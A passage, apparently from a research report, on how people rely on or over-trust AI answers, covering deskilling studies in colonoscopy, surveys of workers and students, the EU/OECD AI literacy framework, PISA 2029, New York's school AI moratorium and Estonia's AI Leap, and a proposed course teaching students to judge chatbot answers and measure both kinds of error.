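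In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had found before the software arrived, though that difference could be chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, we would expect them to do at least as well as before with the AI's help. The lower rate in both groups makes it more plausible that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened.

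A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
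|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but they kept no clear benefit after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial doesn't completely rule out a loss like the one in Poland.

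Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI's effect on how doctors work may disappear when they stop using it. If so, the effect would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill, and hospitals might limit it by scheduling longer periods without AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though the doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

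### What workers and students report

Surveys can reach people whose work leaves no accessible record. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 people who mainly work with information for examples of how they used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

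This is consistent with Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. But the survey can't show that the trusting workers judged badly. Someone who asks AI to put a list in alphabetical order is confident in it for good reason and has little to think critically about. The workers also rated their own confidence and described their own thinking, and a worker who feels capable may describe everything they do more favourably. So raising people's self-confidence might not improve their judgment, and it could do harm if they don't know the subject.

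Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a survey of 666 people, is often cited as evidence that AI weakens thinking. People who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for much of the link. But Gerlich surveyed everyone only once, so the results can't show which came first. People who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more often, which would produce the same correlation. Age and education also make the link harder to interpret, because younger people used AI more and scored lower, while people with more education scored higher. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for years or randomly assign some to use AI less.

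How much people use AI may also be the wrong thing to measure. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, gives the example of two students who hand in the same paper. One used AI to check citations and challenge claims she was unsure about, while the other asked it for the whole argument and built on that. A survey that measures only how often they use AI could give them the same score.

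Hossain surveyed 382 students at a public American university and sorted them by how much control they kept over their ideas and how critically they evaluated the AI's text. About 34% were "strategic" users, who were deliberate and critical. "Instrumental" and "dialogic" users made up about 30% each, and only 4.5% (about 17 students) were "dependent", letting the AI take over much of the thinking. Students' knowledge of AI predicted which type they were, while their beliefs about its value predicted how heavily they used it. If that pattern holds up, persuading students that AI is less useful might make them use it less without making them more careful with it.

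The strategic users scored lowest on every measure of how well their writing turned out. Hossain argues that this was due to the wording of the questions, which took the form "I use generative AI tools to achieve X". A student who writes a good essay with little help has to disagree, and so gets a low score. This explanation is convincing, but it means the scores don't show whether strategic users wrote better, and nobody marked their essays for this comparison.

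Larger surveys mostly measure how common AI use is. In a 2025 survey of 1,041 British undergraduates, cited by Hossain, 92% used AI in some form, up from 66% a year earlier, and 88% had used it for assessed work. Anthropic similarly reports from its own records that educators use Claude to build lesson materials and automate routine work, but not how often they find and correct mistakes before a lesson reaches students.

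### What logs and surveys miss

Chat logs don't show what people do after they close the chat. If two club treasurers ask a chatbot whether their clubs must register for sales tax and get the same wrong answer, their logs are identical even if one then looks up the rule on the tax office's website and the other does what the chatbot said. A log can also make someone look more careful than they are, because a user who types "are you sure?" may accept whatever comes next.

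Overreliance is especially hard to see in a log because most logs don't record which answers were wrong. If a chatbot gets 20 of 1,000 factual answers wrong and people accept 16 of those, the 16 conversations will look just like the hundreds in which people accepted a right answer. So the low rates in the study by Sharma and colleagues don't contradict the high rates of overreliance in the laboratory. The laboratory rates count only wrong answers, while Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of distortion or dependence in conversations of every kind, and someone can accept a false tax rule without showing any such sign.

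Surveys can ask whether people check an AI's answers outside the chat, but people may not remember, or may prefer to describe themselves as careful. Honest answers may also be wrong. French pupils' accounts of their own habits did not predict what they did with a chatbot, and people who used ChatGPT on logic questions overestimated their scores.

The clearest conflict with the experiments is that the university students ignored good advice far more often than people in the puzzle experiments did. If students still do this, a course that only warned them about AI's mistakes might lead them to ignore good advice even more often.

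To find out how often people act on wrong answers in ordinary life, researchers could combine chat logs with questionnaires, since neither can show this alone. They could ask volunteers to share their chat logs and the websites they visit, as Yazan and colleagues did in an experiment with a browser extension. Experts could then mark a sample of the chatbot's answers as right or wrong, and the volunteers could report a week later what they had done with each one. Such a study would be expensive and intrusive, and people who knew about it might check answers more than usual.

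## What curricula ask for and what a course could train

Governments and school systems are deciding what to teach about AI without waiting for better records of how people use it. Their curricula are good evidence of what officials and educators want young people to learn, but only trials can show whether the lessons work.

### The international framework

On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the final version of their AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary schools. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. That is wide agreement about aims, but the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists "limited understanding of effective AI-supported pedagogies" among the problems schools face.

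The framework divides 19 competences into four domains:

| Domain | Competences | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Recognise AI, judge its answers and consider its effects |
| Create with AI | 4 | Develop their own ideas with AI's help |
| Manage AI | 4 | Decide which parts of a task to give to AI |
| Shape AI | 4 | Investigate how AI systems work and improve them |

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026) divides each competence into basic, intermediate and advanced levels. The competence closest to independent judgment is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected." At the basic level, pupils learn why and how to verify an answer, for example by comparing an AI's solution to a maths problem with their teacher's method. At the intermediate level, they check an AI's restaurant tips for their home town against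 other sources. Advanced learners compare several AI accounts of a historical event with trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report. They have to justify accepting an answer as well as rejecting it, so the competence covers both under-reliance and overreliance.

Another competence is "Decide whether to use AI systems based on the nature of the task." In one activity, the teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice and can change corners if a classmate convinces them. Rowe writes that refusing to use AI, or limiting its use, can be "a responsible and informed choice".

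Two competences concern a system's purpose. In the first, learners analyse whether using a system "aligns with ethical principles and human values". In the second, they find out how the system is meant to work, "whom it is designed for" and where it falls short. The interactive version of the AILit Framework illustrates the second with a navigation app that shortens some people's journeys but may bring congestion, noise and danger to certain neighbourhoods. In a related activity, pupils decide what would make a music recommender successful, then compare its suggestions for different users.

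None of the framework's 19 competences has learners say how confident they are, or leave a question open when they don't know enough to answer it. The framework also teaches that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality". A pupil who takes this literally may expect a chatbot to fail at problems that leading models now solve, and so reject correct answers. It would be safer to teach that a chatbot's reliability varies from task to task.

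Romano (2026), in *AILit Framework*, says that UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for students was one of the models for the newer framework. The UNESCO framework has 12 competencies in four strands (a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques, and system design), with three levels in each. It puts more emphasis on building AI than the newer one does, and its design strand starts with whether a problem needs AI. That makes it a good basis for questioning a system's purpose, but none of its competencies is mainly about whether to accept a particular answer.

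### What PISA will observe

PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, and its 2029 round will include media and AI literacy. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the assessment, which may change after a field trial in 2028. It covers five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, finding and using content, analysing and evaluating it, working with others, and creating. The experts who helped write the draft recommend spending a quarter of the time on analysing and evaluating. That would be about 15 minutes, since the tasks take about an hour (Piacentini, 2025, *Shaping Future Success*).

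Some tasks only ask students what they would do, such as when they would use a chatbot. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not match real behaviour, so they also plan longer tasks on a simulated computer. In their example, the student plays a journalist whose manager asks them to verify a trending news story. The student searches a simulated internet, rates the story as accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, and sends the manager the sources. The OECD would score what students do during the task as well as their answers.

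PISA would therefore observe behaviour, but in the example the manager has told the student to verify the story, and a list of steps appears beside the message. Such a task can show whether students can check a claim, but not whether they would think to check it without being told. To test that, the OECD could put a chatbot's wrong answer into a task about something else and see which students check it.

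The mix of true and false stories will matter too. The draft recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism", and if most of the stories are false, a student who distrusts everything will look skilled. If enough of the stories are accurate, the three-way rating would let the OECD count both how often students believe false stories and how often they doubt accurate ones.

PISA's results will not show which curriculum works, because countries with different curricula also differ in many other ways. PISA will also leave much of the "Shape AI" domain unmeasured, because it will omit most questions about training data and design. Piacentini says these are harder to capture in a large test.

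### New York, Estonia and China

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI in its public schools, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade (about age 14). It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The moratorium makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

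High-school students will take two 45-minute modules on how AI works, privacy, bias and suitable uses. The listed topics do not include practice in telling right answers from wrong ones. Up to 50,000 of these students can also join one of five supervised pilots. In one pilot, students examine AI answers for bias and faulty reasoning, though in no more than two assignments per marking period.

A majority of the New York City Council wanted the city to go further and had asked for a two-year pause, citing concerns about privacy and critical thinking, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York city kids no AI until high school* (2026). The head of a technology industry group welcomed the safeguards but wanted high-school students to have more time with career-related AI tools. Los Angeles went further than New York in one respect by halting the use of AI on school-owned devices for students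 of every age, according to Education Week (2026).

A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will make recommendations to New York's schools in April 2027. The coalition will have trouble isolating the moratorium's effect, because the moratorium covers nearly all younger pupils and new limits on screen time began in the same year.

Estonia has chosen supervised use for older students. Its national programme, AI Leap, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, and it also trains their teachers. One aim is to prevent "lazy AI use", according to Euronews (2026). Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that in early tests of the programme's learning app, students liked that it asked them questions instead of giving them answers. The app became available to all students in the programme in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under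 half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of the 20,000. Results on learning were due later in 2026.

Even Estonia was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, the programme's chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. The Chinese education ministry's 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own, but let older students use them with growing independence.

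### Restricting AI early or practising with it

The main argument for waiting is that people need knowledge to judge an answer, and they gain much of it by working without help. In Research in Estonia's *Start with the teachers* (2025), the Estonian researcher Tammets says schools should build a solid foundation before higher-order thinking. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues say students can't think critically about media and AI unless they read fluently and have a grounding in science and mathematics. The trial in Turkey partly supports this argument, since students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam. But the students were in high school, where New York still allows some AI, and those who practised with a chatbot that gave hints did not do worse.

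Supporters of supervised practice can reply that a school ban doesn't stop children using chatbots at home. The European Commission says 68% of teenagers already use AI. A pupil who copies homework answers from a chatbot gets no feedback on which ones were wrong, but a teacher can give that feedback. The French workshop suggests that pupils of 13 to 15 can learn to question a chatbot more actively. No published trial seems to have compared children who started using AI at different ages, so the eighth-grade limit is a cautious guess.

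The two sides disagree more about using chatbots than about teaching judgment, because pupils can practise judging AI answers on paper. New York's moratorium covers software that pupils use themselves, so a teacher could still print ten chatbot answers to fraction problems, four of them wrong. Finding the mistakes would give a class of 11-year-olds practice in both fractions and judgment.

### What EU law requires

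Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams or ranks job applicants. It requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In flight simulations, people whom psychologists had taught about automation bias still missed problems that the system failed to report.

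The EU has since delayed these duties and weakened a separate duty on AI literacy through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules for high-risk uses such as exams and hiring will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act sets a duty on AI literacy for any organisation that supplies AI or uses it at work. The original wording, reprinted in *EU AI Act*, required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures to help staff develop it, but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The new text also names the framework for schools as a reference point for future recommendations.

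An employer could probably meet a duty to support AI literacy with an online course that nobody tests. The duty covers only staff and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf, so it does nothing for pupils or people using a chatbot at home.

### A course unit in six exercises

A short course could train the skills that these policies mostly leave out. The unit below would take about six lessons with students aged 14 or older, or with adults. The teacher needs a set of pre-checked chatbot answers on a subject the class has already studied, because students can't spot errors in a field they know nothing about.

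**Students commit to an answer first.** Before they see the chatbot's answer, they write down their own and one reason for it, and "I don't know" is allowed. This record keeps them from persuading themselves later that they had agreed with the chatbot all along. If they use a live chatbot, they should not show it their answer until it has replied, because it may repeat what they wrote. The evidence for this exercise is weak, because experiments that made people think before seeing the AI's answer had mixed results.

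**Rate one's confidence.** Students read the chatbot's answers and write down the chance that each is right. After 20 answers, the teacher reveals which were correct, and each student works out their average rating for the right answers and for the wrong ones. A student whose averages are 80% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones can hardly tell them apart, while a student with averages of 85% and 45% can. Students also compare their overall average with the share of answers that were right. If the chatbot got 14 of the 20 right (70%) and a student's average rating was 90%, the student trusted it too much. The evidence for this exercise is weak and indirect. A short course in probability made forecasters modestly more accurate, but nobody seems to have tested such training on AI answers.

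Judging a mix of right and wrong answers, with feedback, deserves the most time. Students accept or reject 20 answers, all in the same confident tone, and learn after each one whether they judged it correctly and how they could have known. One answer might contradict its own explanation, while another might cite a page on the right subject that doesn't settle the question. The set should also include surprising answers that are true, or students will learn to reject whatever sounds odd.

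In the first round, ten of the 20 answers are wrong, which gives students plenty of errors to learn from. In the second, only two are wrong, and the teacher tells students so beforehand. A student who still rejects 30% of the right answers will wrongly discard five or six of them and catch at most two errors. Without the second round, the lesson might teach students that chatbots are wrong half the time.

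*Strategies for Creating Uncertainty in the AI Era* (Wazan, 2026) proposes an exam in which students give a first answer and then question an AI, which the teacher may have instructed to produce plausible but wrong explanations. The software records every exchange, so the teacher can see how each student reached a final answer. This is a promising way to mark reasoning, but students who know that the exam's AI is often rigged may learn only to distrust it.

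Experiments give fairly strong evidence that feedback helps people learn how far to trust a particular chatbot. The evidence that it helps them learn which answers to trust is only weak, because the people who improved at this in the puzzle experiments had also been paid and had become better at the puzzles themselves.

In one exercise, students get a longer chatbot answer and five minutes to check a single claim in it. They choose the claim that would change their decision most if it were false. For the club treasurer, that might be whether a tax exemption covers clubs like hers, rather than the year the law was passed. They search in neutral words, find a source outside the chatbot, and ask whether that page would look any different if the chatbot's answer were wrong. Then they say whether the check changed their mind, which it often shouldn't. The evidence for this kind of checking is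 strong for judging websites, where lessons in lateral reading have worked, but weak for chatbot answers, because visiting more websites did not clearly help people catch a chatbot's errors.

**Practice in saying "I don't know".** Students answer ten questions with a chatbot's answers beside them, under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If a student is sure of six answers, all correct, and guesses the other four, getting one right, the total is −2. Answering "I don't know" to those four would have given a total of 6.

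| Scoring | Guesses the last four | Says "I don't know" to the last four |
|---|---|---|
| One point per right answer | 7 | 6 |
| Three points off per wrong answer | −2 | 6 |

Students who decline a question also write down what they would need to find out to answer it, so that "I don't know" leads to a next step. They can't do well by declining everything, because that scores zero. No published trial seems to have tested teaching this. When people were paid under a milder version of the rule, those with AI declined only slightly more often, so teachers can't count on the scoring to work by itself.

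**Students can practise asking what a system was built to achieve.** They imagine that a navigation app sends 300 cars an hour past a primary school, saving each driver two minutes. Before discussing whether the route is good, they write down what result would count as failure. They then work out what the app minimises, for whom, what it leaves out and who chose the goal. The drivers save ten hours in total, but the class can't work out from that figure how much extra danger to the children would be acceptable. A second case should be one where speed matters most, such as an ambulance route, so that students don't learn to condemn every efficient system. The evidence for this exercise is weak, because students in the MIT pilot improved mainly at something they had just practised.

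### A test that counts both kinds of error

A final test should use 40 new answers, 20 right and 20 wrong, including some on a subject the course did not cover. Students accept or reject each one without feedback or a reminder to be careful. The teacher counts the wrong answers they accept and the right answers they reject. Two imaginary courses show why both numbers matter:

| | Right answers rejected, of 20 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | d′ |
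|---|---|---|---|
| Before either course | 2 | 14 | 0.76 |
| After course A | 6 | 8 | 0.78 |
| After course B | 2 | 8 | 1.53 |

Both courses cut the number of wrong answers students accepted from 14 to 8, so a test that counted only overreliance would rate the courses equally. But course A only made students warier, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, hardly changed. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, students who had taken neither course would make 130 mistakes in every 1,000 answers, rejecting 95 right ones and accepting 35 wrong ones. They would make 305 mistakes after course A and 115 after course B. Course A would therefore leave students worse off unless accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

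The test could also let students answer "I don't know", as long as the teacher reports those replies separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. A student who says it mostly about the wrong answers has learned something useful, while one who says it equally often about both may only be more hesitant. A few items should be plans that are factually correct but serve the wrong goal, like the care plan with no evening visits, mixed with plans that serve the right one.

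Researchers would have to randomly assign classes to the course or to ordinary lessons, then test them all, to find out whether the course caused any improvement. The Estonian trial of a short text, with 36 students and eight answers each, had a margin of error of about 0.6 on the difference in d′. With 40 answers each, about 115 students would reduce that to roughly 0.15 if every decision were independent. Classmates share a teacher and tend to answer alike, so a real trial would need several times as many students.

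Researchers should repeat the test two or three months later without telling students they are being tested. A history teacher, for instance, could hand out a chatbot's summary containing two errors as background for an essay, say nothing about checking it, and see which students repeat the errors and which reject correct parts of the summary. Afterwards, the teacher should point out the errors so that no student goes on believing them.
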